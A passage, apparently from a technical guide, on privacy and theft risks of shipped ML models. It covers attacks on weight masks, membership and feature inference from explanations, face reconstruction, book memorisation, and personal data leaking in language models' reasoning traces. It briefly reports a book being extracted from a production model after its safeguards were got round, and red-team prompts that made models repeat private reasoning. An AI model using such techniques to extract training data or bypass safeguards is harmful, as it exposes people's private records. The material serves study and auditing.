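The schemes had seemed safe because, as the last row shows, someone who uses the masked weights as they are does worse than someone who ignores them. After the attack, however, no copy fell more than 3 percentage points short of the one made from the real weights. The broken schemes include TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak, all published at leading conferences in 2025.

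Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once, but the result hardly varied across sixty combinations, so chance is unlikely to explain it. They tested the masks rather than the complete systems around them, and used models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models that write free text remain untested.

The team also proposed a repair that mixes several columns together, and likewise several rows. Against it, the attack's average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about what a thief could get from the public model alone. But the team tested the repair against the old attack unchanged, and a thief who knew about the mixing would adapt. They explicitly make no claim of general security. ArrowCloak's history supports their caution. It was also a repair, proposed by researchers who had just broken earlier schemes, and it was broken about a year later.

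The partition may also be too slow. In the team's prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds with the repair and 923 with ArrowCloak. The graphics chip accounted for only about 5 milliseconds of that, and masking, unmasking and moving data took up the rest. A finished product should be much faster, because the prototype ran in Python and passed its data through general-purpose network connections, but it would have to remove most of that overhead to make the partition worthwhile.

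### Withholding a small part

LoREnc, from Ahn and colleagues, leaves the most important part of the model out of the shipped file. It splits the weights into W = W̃ + L, where L is the low-rank matrix that captures as much of W as possible, and ships only W̃. The missing part travels in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for one task. If the adapter would normally add BA, the authorised version adds L + BA, and

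W̃ + (L + BA) = W + BA

The adapter is itself incomplete without a key, and the design assumes a trusted execution environment will protect that key. On a phone, the extra arithmetic added only 0.22% to the running time of the part of an image generator that fitted in memory.

Without the key, the generator produced meaningless pictures. Its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its description, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Retraining the damaged model on 100,000 examples raised the score to 0.231. Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original, but retraining recovered about three quarters of the loss, and a thief with more data might recover more.

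Removing L is also algebraically the same as adding a low-rank mask of −L. The Tsinghua team did not test LoREnc, and their attack needs a public model for comparison. Their result therefore does not show that LoREnc is broken, but it is a reason for outsiders to test it. Ahn and colleagues claim only that LoREnc resists the attacks they tried, and they assume that the key does not leak.

### When one exposed device endangers the others

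Theft can harm users as well as the owner, because an app usually installs the same model on every device. An attacker can study the copy on one phone, design an input that fools it, and use that input against the copies on other people's phones.

Outsiders can quickly use an extracted model to create inputs that mislead it, as happened with Apple's NeuralHash. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child abuse in photos bound for iCloud. NeuralHash, a neural network on the device, would turn each photo into a short code to compare with the codes of known images. Within two weeks, a developer had extracted a version of the network from Apple's software, and others soon used it to produce pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that the plan included further checks on its servers. It later abandoned the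 plan.

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested VeilNN, which is meant to limit such attacks by giving each user a slightly different model. It adds, splits and merges parts of the network and perturbs the weights, while trying to preserve the answers to ordinary inputs. An adversarial input made for one phone should then fail more often on another.

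VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19% of attempts across five methods of attacking image classifiers. The variation lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Common defences did far worse in the same setting. Adversarial training, which adds deceptive examples to the training data, stopped none of the attacks, because the attacker could study the hardened model too. Retraining a separate model for each device came closer to VeilNN, but it is expensive.

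Stopping half of the attacks may be worthwhile if each attempt carries a risk for the attacker, for example when a bank locks an account after a few failed face scans. It helps less if the attacker can try many devices and needs to fool only some of them. The company must also guard the original model from which it makes the variants, because 80% of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had it.

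### Deciding what to ship

A company should assume that someone will eventually copy any model it ships, and estimate the harm a copy could do. Sun and colleagues put the possible loss in the millions of dollars, depending on what the model cost to develop and how much revenue it brings in. For some models, the security risk is more serious than the financial loss. Many of the apps they found used models to check that a live person was in front of the camera, and a thief could study such a model to get past the check.

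How much the company loses by shipping the weights also depends on how secret the model would have been otherwise. A server keeps the weights private, but competitors can still send it inputs and train a copy on the answers, and explanations can make that easier. If the clinic's risk model is a simple weighted score, it consists of about thirteen numbers, and a competitor could work them out by filling in the form repeatedly. Doctors already use many risk scores whose formulas are public. The software company probably loses little by shipping this model.

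Tuning a public model makes masks less reliable, since the thief has the original for comparison. The Tsinghua results suggest that the tuned weights are still worth stealing, even though the starting model is public. With the same small amount of data, a thief who had only the public model reached 62.5% accuracy, while one who had the tuned weights reached 91.1%. That gap of almost 29 points came from the owner's training data and work. A company whose advantage lies in private data should therefore value the tuned weights by what it would cost a rival to collect similar data.

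Finally, the company needs a plan for replacing or withdrawing the model. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine learning software but no model, which means they fetched the model after installation. This lets a company correct a faulty model without waiting for users to update the app. A web page can likewise load the corrected model on the next visit. Replacement protects a fraud detector fairly well, because an old copy loses value as fraudsters change their methods, but a stolen heart-disease model may stay useful for years.

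An update cannot retrieve a copy that somebody has saved. Licence checks also offer limited control. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies used the same model licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. An expiry date is a sensible precaution for medical software because it stops a phone that has been offline for a year from continuing to produce estimates with a model the company has withdrawn.

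For commercial purposes, the clinic's supplier can ship the small risk model and keep on a server the large language model that answers visitors' questions. The decision also matters to the 1,000 former patients whose records were used to train the risk model. Its weights can reveal something about those records, and the supplier cannot take that information back once the model is on visitors' devices.

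## Testing whether explanations or weights reveal training records

An attacker attempting membership inference on the clinic's page can use its explanations as well as its scores, whether the model runs on a server or in the browser. Researchers have found three signs of membership in explanations: the size of a feature attribution, the distance to a counterfactual, and how fast the model's confidence falls when the attacker alters the features the explanation marks as important.

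### The size of the explanation

Suppose the clinic's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The input gradient for answer i is then

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × wᵢ

The weights are the same for everyone, so only the factor p(1 − p) differs between people. It is 0.16 at p = 0.80 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so every bar in the chart is about 16 times as long for the person at 80% as for the person at 99%. An overfitted model makes more confident predictions on its training records than on other people's, so gradients tend to be smaller for members. The attacker can calculate the variance of the bars and guess "member" when it is below a threshold.

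For this simple model, the chart gives the attacker no new information if the page also shows the score, because p determines p(1 − p). The chart would add information if the page showed only "refer" or "do not refer". In a neural network, two inputs with the same score can have different gradients, so the chart may add information even when the page shows the score.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested the variance attack on neural networks trained on six datasets. They ran it 100 times per dataset with equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

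| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Did gradient variance reveal members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
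| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

On the last two datasets, where the models barely overfitted, no attack beat guessing, even with access to the loss (the model's error on the record). The image models overfitted badly, but gradients vary so much between pictures that a single threshold could not separate members from non-members. The clinic's model resembles the models for those last two datasets. It also asks for only twelve features, and in tests on synthetic data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradient size and membership below about 100 features.

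They also tested LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and found that attacks using either one did no better than guessing. The evidence on LIME is thin because LIME is slow to compute and the team used only 1,000 training records per model. In that smaller test, attacks using the plain gradient failed on the shopping data too, so only the hospital-stay result suggests that LIME is safer than the plain gradient.

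Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, got round the problem with images by comparing each picture with itself. For each target picture, the attacker trains shadow models, which are stand-ins for the real one, some with the picture in their training data and some without. The attacker then measures the size of the explanation in both groups, fits a bell curve to each, and calculates

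likelihood ratio = probability of the observed size if the picture is a member ÷ probability if it is not

Carlini and colleagues had introduced this method as LiRA, which used the model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, with fine-tuned image models, the explanation version identified 9.3% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Loss-based LiRA identified 5.4%, and a fixed threshold on variance identified about 0.1%, the rate expected by chance.

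The result depended heavily on the explanation and the data. The attack found only 0.6% of members on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and about 1% on road signs with the most revealing explanation. Huang and colleagues call their comparison with LiRA a brief proof of concept, since it covers one model and one type of explanation. Still, it shows that the earlier failure on images was partly a weakness of the attack. Training shadow models for each target takes a lot of computation for large networks but only seconds for a model like the clinic's.

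### Explanations made of training records

If a page explains a result by listing the training records that influenced it most, an attacker can check without statistical analysis whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker enters the record and looks for it in the list, where it is likely to appear because a training record usually influences its own prediction. This test produces no false positives, since the page lists only training records.

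Shokri and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 2,000 records each and explained every prediction by listing the five training records that influenced it most. When they queried a model with one of its own training records, the explanation included that record 63% of the time for the data on diabetic patients and 21% of the time for the census data. For diabetic patients under ten, it always did, although these children made up only 0.2% of the data, about four per model. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so this kind of explanation exposes the patients who are easiest to recognise. With repeated queries, one of the team's methods recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training examples from a classifier of dogs and fish, but only about 4% of the diabetic patients' records.

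### The distance to a counterfactual

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so changing the decision for one of them may take a larger change to the input. In a logistic regression that refers patients at p = 0.5, the distance from a patient's record x to the boundary is |w·x + b| ÷ ‖w‖. The numerator is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 1.4 at p = 0.80, so the nearest counterfactual is more than three times as far away for the patient at p = 0.99.

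Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether an attacker could use this distance after seeing one counterfactual per person. They trained neural networks on census records, diabetic patients' records and HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features. They tried three ways of producing counterfactuals and two attacks. One attack applies a fixed threshold to the distance, and the other is a likelihood-ratio test that uses shadow models to estimate the distance expected for a non-member.

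The strongest result came from the likelihood-ratio test on HELOC, with counterfactuals from a generative model trained to produce realistic records. The area under the ROC curve was 0.679, and the attack found 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the census and diabetes data, the area was between 0.497 and 0.510, which is chance level. The area is an average, so it can hide a leak. On HELOC with counterfactuals from a random search, it was 0.503, but the attack still found 3.72% of members at the same false-positive rate.

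Where the signal was strongest, members had closer counterfactuals, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that generative models produce outputs close to their own training records, and that this outweighed the effect of the boundary. An attacker would first have to find out whether members have closer or more distant counterfactuals, for example by testing shadow models. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies attacks designed for synthetic data to counterfactuals.

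### The fall in confidence

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used explanations to find where a model is fragile. The attacker requests an explanation of a picture and replaces the most important pixels with a blend of their neighbours, a few per cent at a time, recording how far the model's confidence falls. The attacker then repeats the process, starting with the least important pixels. A classifier trained on a shadow model combines the two confidence curves with the loss and guesses whether the picture was in the training data.

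When the important pixels were removed first, the model's confidence usually fell faster for members than for other pictures. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model relies more on a few key features when it recognises a picture from its training data. The difference remained among pictures with equally small losses, which an attack based on loss alone cannot tell apart. The equivalent on the clinic's page would be to change the answers with the longest bars and watch the score.

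The attack worked with all seven explanation methods tested, including LIME and SHAP. The attack uses LIME only to rank the pixels, so the variance attack's failure on LIME does not mean that LIME explanations are safe to publish.

### Surrogates of the whole model

Some companies publish a global surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree that imitates the whole of a complex one. Naretto and Giannotti (2022), in *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers*, found that publishing such trees made membership inference more successful. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the attack worked better on surrogates of overfitted models than on those of models that generalised well.

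A tree can reveal information about the training records because its builder often reuses them. For example, a branch for women under 35 who smoke and have a systolic blood pressure above 180 may exist because of a single patient. A tree built only from the model's answers to invented inputs cannot contain more information about the patients than the model does, though it may make that information easier to find.

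*Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) presents REVEAL, a general procedure for comparing the privacy exposure of a model and its surrogates. It runs the same attacks on both, including attacks that need only the predicted label. Although a company can limit queries to a server, it cannot control what people do with a surrogate decision tree they have downloaded.

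### What the explanation adds

A company deciding whether to show a chart needs to know how much the chart adds to what the score already reveals. Oksuz and colleagues call this marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = attack success with output and explanation − attack success with output only

The attacker must have the same other data and number of queries in both terms. Many studies compare a new attack that uses explanations with an old one that does not, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the explanation. Liu and colleagues checked this by running their attack without explanations, altering blocks of similar pixels instead. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with ranges covering the seven explanation methods.

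| Dataset | Best standard attack, output only | New attack without explanations | New attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% to 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| CINIC-10 (images) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% to 1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the best version found about ten times as many members as the older attack, but explanations account for at most 1.3 points of the 4.7-point gain. On CINIC-10, explanations account for the entire gain. These attributions are approximate because disturbing blocks also differs from disturbing single pixels.

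Explanations helped an attacker less when the attacker had more shadow models. On CIFAR-10, adding the new attack to LiRA raised the share of members found from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16 shadow models, but only from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256. Shokri and colleagues had found no gain from combining an explanation with the loss. Huang and colleagues tested explanations and the loss separately and left the combination for later work, so their 9.3% does not measure how much explanations reveal beyond the loss.

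Counterfactuals helped the attacker more in *Explanations Leak* (2026), which tested models on recordings of brain activity. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also saw counterfactuals. The study would be more useful if it reported the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

### From hit rates to names

A flag means less when members are rare, as in the earlier example of the town of 100,000 people. The general rule is:

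odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The HELOC attack flags 5.13% of members and 1% of non-members, so being flagged multiplies a person's odds of being a member by about five. If half the people tested are members, 84% of those flagged are members. If one in a hundred is, as in the town, only about 5% of those flagged are members, because the attack would flag about 51 patients and 990 others. An employer could not conclude much from a flagged name, but an attacker who already suspected that person of being a member would have good reason to suspect them more.

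If the CIFAR-100 rates applied to the town, the attack without explanations would flag 39 patients and 99 others, so 28% of its guesses would be right. With the most revealing explanation, it would flag 52 patients and the same 99 others, so the marginal leakage would be 13 patients and 34% of its guesses would be right.

### What shipped weights add

Someone with the weights can run the model as often as they like, read exact scores, and calculate any gradient or counterfactual. So if the clinic's page downloads the model, hiding the chart on that page does little to protect the training records.

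The shipped files may themselves contain records. A nearest-neighbour model stores its training records, and a support vector machine stores some of them. A SHAP explainer may come with a sample of real patients' records. Anyone can open these files, so the company should search them for records before running any statistical test.

For other models, researchers disagree about how much the weights help. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in 2019 that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible membership attack needs only the loss, which an attacker with a person's record and true outcome can calculate from the model's output. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the argument fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, and designed an attack that benefits from the weights.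 Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, note a lack of research on how much a network's hidden features help an attacker.

Logistic regression shows what weights can reveal in the worst case. If training has fully converged, with no penalty on large weights, the errors on the training records balance:

Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ) × (1, xⱼ) = 0

Here yⱼ is 1 if patient j had heart disease and 0 if not. Suppose an attacker knows 999 of the 1,000 patients' records. The missing patient's term must be the negative of the sum of the other 999 terms. The first entry of the missing term is p − y, which is negative if the patient had the disease. Dividing the other twelve entries by p − y gives the patient's twelve answers. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study attackers with this much knowledge in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*.

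Few attackers know 999 of 1,000 records, and with two records missing the equations no longer have a single solution. Rounding the weights would also make the recovered record less exact. Still, the example shows why differential privacy assumes such a well-informed attacker, who can recover a patient's complete record from just thirteen model parameters. If the model ran on a server, visitors could work out the same parameters from its scores, so shipping the weights adds little to the risk. A large neural network can store far more detail about individual records.

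### Text that language models memorise

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which reveals much more than whether a record was used in training. With open weights, a researcher can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a given passage, without repeatedly generating text until it appears. The researcher gives the model the start of the passage and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to each token that follows. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the whole continuation about 61% of the time.

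Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. It had memorised much less of most other books. These figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary patient, because a hospital letter may appear in training data only once, while famous books appear many times in copies and quotations.

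Models can leak this way even when their weights stay on a server. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 by asking for continuations. They recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Once a company knows about such answers, it can at least block them on its server, but it can't change the copies of open weights that other people hold.

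Membership inference on language models has been harder. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on models of up to a billion parameters. The attack beat chance, but in practical settings the area under the ROC curve stayed below 0.7. This offers little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient letters, because each letter influences the model more than it would in a huge dataset.

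### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a company that ships a model has an incentive to call it anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed such claims in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model must make both of these events very unlikely for the people in its training data:

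- someone extracts their personal data from the model itself, including by methods that give only probable answers;
- someone obtains their personal data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training text among the attacks a company can test for, but it sets no numerical limit on their success.

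Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data because their weights contain only statistical relationships between fragments of text. This is hard to defend as a general rule because some models have memorised books. A model that can reproduce most of a novel from such relationships might also reproduce a letter about a patient.

Where the model runs also matters under the opinion, because the public can try attacks on a published model that outsiders could not try on one used only by a company's employees. The clinic's model runs in the browser, so it counts as published. Successful membership inference would be strong evidence that the model is not anonymous. A low average success rate would not be enough to establish anonymity, since one unusual patient may still be easy to identify.

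### Auditing a model

The software company can test its own model before release, and it has an advantage over any attacker because it knows which records the model was trained on.

1. **List what outsiders receive.** This includes labels, scores and their number of decimal places, charts, counterfactuals, surrogates and every downloaded file. Search the files for stored patient records first.

2. **Find comparable non-members.** The company needs, say, 1,000 other patients from the same department and the same years. If the non-members come from a later year, the attack may detect a change in the hospital's equipment and look like a privacy leak. Remove anyone who appears in both groups.

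3. **Train shadow models.** Train 200 models in the same way as the real one, each on a random half of the 2,000 records, so that every record is a member of about 100 models. The clinic's model is small enough for this to be cheap. Treat some of the shadow models as targets, and then attack the real model as well.

4. **Run matched attacks.** Start with the strongest attack that uses only the score, such as LiRA. Add the explanation and then the weights, keeping the attacker's data and the number of queries the same. Try explanation size, counterfactual distance and the fall in confidence, because a model that resists one may fail another. If the page offers both a chart and a counterfactual, test them together too.

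5. **Report rare errors honestly.** With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one person. Even with no false positives among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Small differences between attacks also need a check. If adding the chart finds seven members that the score missed but loses two that it had found, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

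6. **Look at individual patients.** For each record, compare how often the attack flags it when it is a member and when it is not. The most exposed may be a 29-year-old with very high cholesterol, whom the average conceals. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting this variation, along with the share of records an attack covers if it targets only the vulnerable ones.

7. **Test language models for memorised text.** Give the model the first half of a training letter and calculate the probability of the rest. Do the same with letters it has never seen, because a standard closing sentence is easy to predict without memorising anyone's letter.

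8. **Translate the rates into names.** Calculate how many flagged people would really be patients, both for a whole town and for a short list of people whom someone already suspects.

9. **Decide in advance what counts as failure.** If the attack succeeds too often, the company can reduce overfitting, remove or coarsen explanations, or use private training, which in Huang and colleagues' tests brought most of the attacks down to about chance. It should then repeat the audit, and do so again whenever it retrains the model or changes what the page displays. Passing shows only that these attacks failed, so a company that ships its weights should keep a wider margin, because it cannot withdraw them when somebody invents a better attack.

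## Testing whether an explanation reveals the person it was made for

A model that passes a membership audit can still put the current visitor's privacy at risk, because the bar chart describes that visitor's own answers. If anyone can connect the chart to the visitor, it is personal data about them, even if their record was never in the training set. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) note that explanations can expose people whose data goes into a query as well as those whose data trained the model.

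The visitor has just typed the answers shown in the chart, so the report threatens their privacy only if it reaches someone else. This can happen if the clinic stores it, the visitor shares it or a thief copies it. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) points out that companies may send explanations to outside firms for analysis and that customers may post them on social media, without realising how sensitive they are.

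Some reports directly reveal the visitor's answers. A counterfactual that recommends "128 instead of 150" includes the visitor's blood pressure. If a chart shows only the answers that raised the risk, an employer who sees a bar for smoking learns that the visitor smokes. Some charts also print each answer next to its bar. It is less obvious what an outsider can recover from the bar lengths alone.

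### From a bar back to an answer

Suppose the clinic's model adds up weighted answers, and the chart shows Shapley values for this sum before the page converts it to a percentage:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Learning the visitor's age replaces the average age in the sum with the real one. If the software fills in unknown answers from the reference data without regard to the known ones, this changes the expected output by the same amount in every ordering of the features. The Shapley value is therefore

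φ = w × (age − mean age)

and an outsider can rearrange it:

age = mean age + φ ÷ w

With a mean age of 50, a weight of 0.03 per year and a bar of 0.45, the visitor's age is 50 + 0.45 ÷ 0.03 = 65.

The outsider needs to know that the model is linear, along with the weight, the mean and the exact length of the bar. Anyone who can use the page can work out the weight and the mean by entering two invented patients who differ only in age. If the bar is 0.30 at age 60 and 0.60 at age 70, the weight is 0.03 and the mean, where the bar would be zero, is 50.

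Toma and Kikuchi's *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics* examines this kind of attack on both Shapley values and LIME. Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi showed theoretically that an attacker can recover the input without error when the model is a linear regression and the Shapley values are exact.

Recovery from real reports is usually approximate. If the page rounds the bar to 0.5, the true value could be from 0.45 to 0.55, which puts the age between 65 and about 68. With a weight of 0.003, the same rounding would leave a range of 33 years, so answers that matter less to the model are harder to recover. In a model whose risk levels off at twenty cigarettes a day, people who smoke twenty and forty can get the same bar. If smoking and blood pressure interact in the model, the bar for smoking depends on both. Software also often estimates Shapley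 values from a random sample of orderings, which adds noise. Google's service used at most 50 orderings when Luo and colleagues ran their tests.

### Tests on commercial explanation services

Luo and colleagues tested whether approximate recovery of a person's data from an explanation is accurate enough to matter. They trained neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of tree-based model on six public datasets, including one of hospital patients with diabetes. They deployed models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and ran IBM's explanation software on their own machine. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so if ages range from 20 to 90, an error of 0.1 means seven years.

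The first attacker has records of other people similar to the target. The attacker sends these records to the service, collects the Shapley values, and trains a small neural network to turn those values back into records. The attacker then feeds the network the target's report. With 100 queries, the average error was about 0.1.

For a neural network trained on census data, the attack's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for using a randomly chosen record as the guess. The attack also beats guessing the median of each feature, a stronger baseline, because the median's average error is at least half that of a random record, or about 0.097.

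The second attacker has no records and sends random inputs. For each feature, this attacker finds inputs whose Shapley values are close to the one in the report and averages those inputs' values for that feature. If the values are too spread out, the attacker makes no estimate. With 100 queries, the attack returned estimates for 28% to 95% of features, depending on the dataset and model, with an average error of about 0.14. Luo and colleagues call the percentage of features estimated the success rate, but it includes inaccurate estimates.

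The features that most influenced the model's predictions were the easiest to recover. In an artificial dataset, three features determined the outcome and nine were random noise. The first attack's error was 0.04 to 0.06 for the three and 0.12 to 0.13 for the nine. A useful chart of heart risk will therefore tend to expose the answers that most affect the prediction, such as smoking and blood pressure.

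Limiting the number of queries would not help much, since going from 100 to 1,600 lowered the first attack's error by only 0.03 for a neural network trained on credit data. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting, generally made the attacks more accurate because it smooths the model. A company that uses dropout to protect its training records could therefore make it easier to infer visitors' data from their reports.

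The first attack did little better than guessing on LIME, with an error of 0.188. This is weak evidence that LIME is safe, because Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values and expect other methods to need their own versions. They also replaced a theorem that had motivated the attack with an empirical discussion, after learning of an error in its proof. The case for recovery from nonlinear models therefore rests on the experiments.

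### Inferring an answer that nobody gave

A report may also reveal facts that were not on the form. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained an attack model to infer people's race and sex from feature attributions. They used four datasets, including census and credit records, and four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. In one version of the experiment, the target model received race and sex as inputs, and in the other, the researchers removed these attributes from its training data and inputs.

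The table shows the average F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged people who belong to the group) with recall (the share of the group that the attack flags), and a perfect score is 1.

| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| The model received race and sex | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| The researchers withheld both | 0.83 | 0.77 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 is high by default when the group is large. If 70% of the people are men, answering "male" for everyone scores 0.82. Duddu and Boutet checked that their attack's precision was better than random guessing on the data they used to tune it, so the attributions contain some signal. They also found that it outperformed earlier attacks that used only the model's predictions, and that adding predictions to the attributions did not help.

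Race and sex had almost no correlation with the other features, so Duddu and Boutet argue that the model had memorised private information. Memorisation cannot explain the results for withheld attributes. The model never received the person's race, so a chart computed from the other answers cannot contain more information about race than those answers do. Several answers together can reveal race even if none does so alone. Oksuz and colleagues also attribute the leak to features that act as proxies.

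For the clinic, this means an employer with only the chart might infer the visitor's ethnicity from it. Someone who already has all twelve answers could in principle guess equally well without the chart.

### Rebuilding a face from a saliency map

When the input is a photo, the attribution is often a saliency map, which marks the pixels or regions that influenced the result. Because the map has the same layout as the photo, it can show where the eyes and mouth are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could use such a map to rebuild a face.

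One target model recognised six emotions in 24,120 photos of 115 people. The team trained this model on half the photos. They used most of the other half to train an attack network and the rest to test it. The attack network reconstructs the original face from the emotion scores and the saliency map. A separate face recogniser then tried to identify the person in each reconstruction.

The drawings made from the emotion scores alone were poor and looked alike. Adding a saliency map made the recogniser up to 33 times as accurate. The gain was this large partly because six emotion scores contain very little information about who someone is. When the target model's own task was to identify 1,000 celebrities, its scores already helped the attacker, and adding the map made the recogniser at most 2.4 times as accurate.

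The type of map also mattered. Plain gradients helped the attacker less than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the model's activations, which can reveal the input. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value helped most, because the resulting map contains much of the photo.

Withholding the map still left some risk. The team trained a substitute model that produced its own maps, then trained the attack network to predict such a map from the target's scores. This made the recogniser up to 2.15 times as accurate as it was with the scores alone.

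The celebrity test probably favours the attacker. The target model had to recognise the same people in both halves of the data, so the attack network had trained on other photos of them, and a stranger's face may be harder to rebuild.

### Personal data in reasoning traces

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If a service shows users the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, the trace is an explanation, even if it is inaccurate. A trace kept only in the company's logs is not meant to explain anything to the user, but it can contain the same personal data. Unlike a bar chart, a trace may state that data in plain words, so someone can read it without mounting an attack.

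In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often private data appears in models' reasoning traces. They gave models the profiles of 20 invented users and asked whether to share a detail, such as the user's age, for a task such as booking a restaurant. The prompt told the models to use placeholders for personal details in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of the traces contained private data anyway. No model used a placeholder in more than 5% of its traces. In about three quarters of the leaks that the team examined, the model had restated the detail it was asked about.

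Hiding the reasoning trace gives only partial protection, since 5.6% of the answers, on average, included some of the reasoning. The team also added an instruction to the prompt that told the model to repeat its reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one detail that a similar attack on the prompt itself had not. Replacing personal details in the trace before the model answered made the answers 3 percentage points more private on average, but 8 points less useful.

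*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) found the same problem with other people's records. In settings such as a hospital's patient portal, the model's instructions contained the records of three invented people and forbade it to reveal anyone's data to another person. Across four families of reasoning models, 3% to 49% of complete replies exposed protected data in the reasoning trace but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks in any model.

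Checking only a model's answers can give a false impression of progress. When Otroshi Shahreza turned on reasoning for one model, Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that leaked protected data fell from 55% to 42%. But 65% of replies leaked protected data in the answer, the reasoning trace or both, so total exposure rose.

Both studies used invented records and open-weight models, whose full traces researchers can read. Many commercial services do not show their raw traces, so their risk depends more on who can read the logs. If the clinic's chatbot stores its traces, the visitor's question about their brother Karl could leave a record of Karl's death as well as the visitor's symptoms.

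### Comparing guesses with and without the report

Before the clinic stores or shares its charts, the software company can measure how much they reveal. It needs a set of test patients, with real or realistically invented records, and a report for each one exactly as the page would produce it, including the rounding. It then trains two guessing models on some of the patients and tests them on the others.

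The first guesser receives what an outsider would probably already know. For an employer, this might be the visitor's sex, job and risk score. The second guesser receives the same facts plus the report, including any counterfactual. As in the membership audit, everything else should be identical, including the training patients and the type of model. The company should run the comparison for each sensitive field, including those the form does not ask about, such as ethnicity.

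The results might look like this for 1,000 invented test patients:

| Field | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Wrong by 9 years on average | Wrong by 2 years on average |
| Smoker or not | 80% correct | 99% correct |
| Ethnicity, not on the form | 85% correct | 86% correct |

Here the report clearly reveals age and smoking. The one-point gain for ethnicity may be due to chance.

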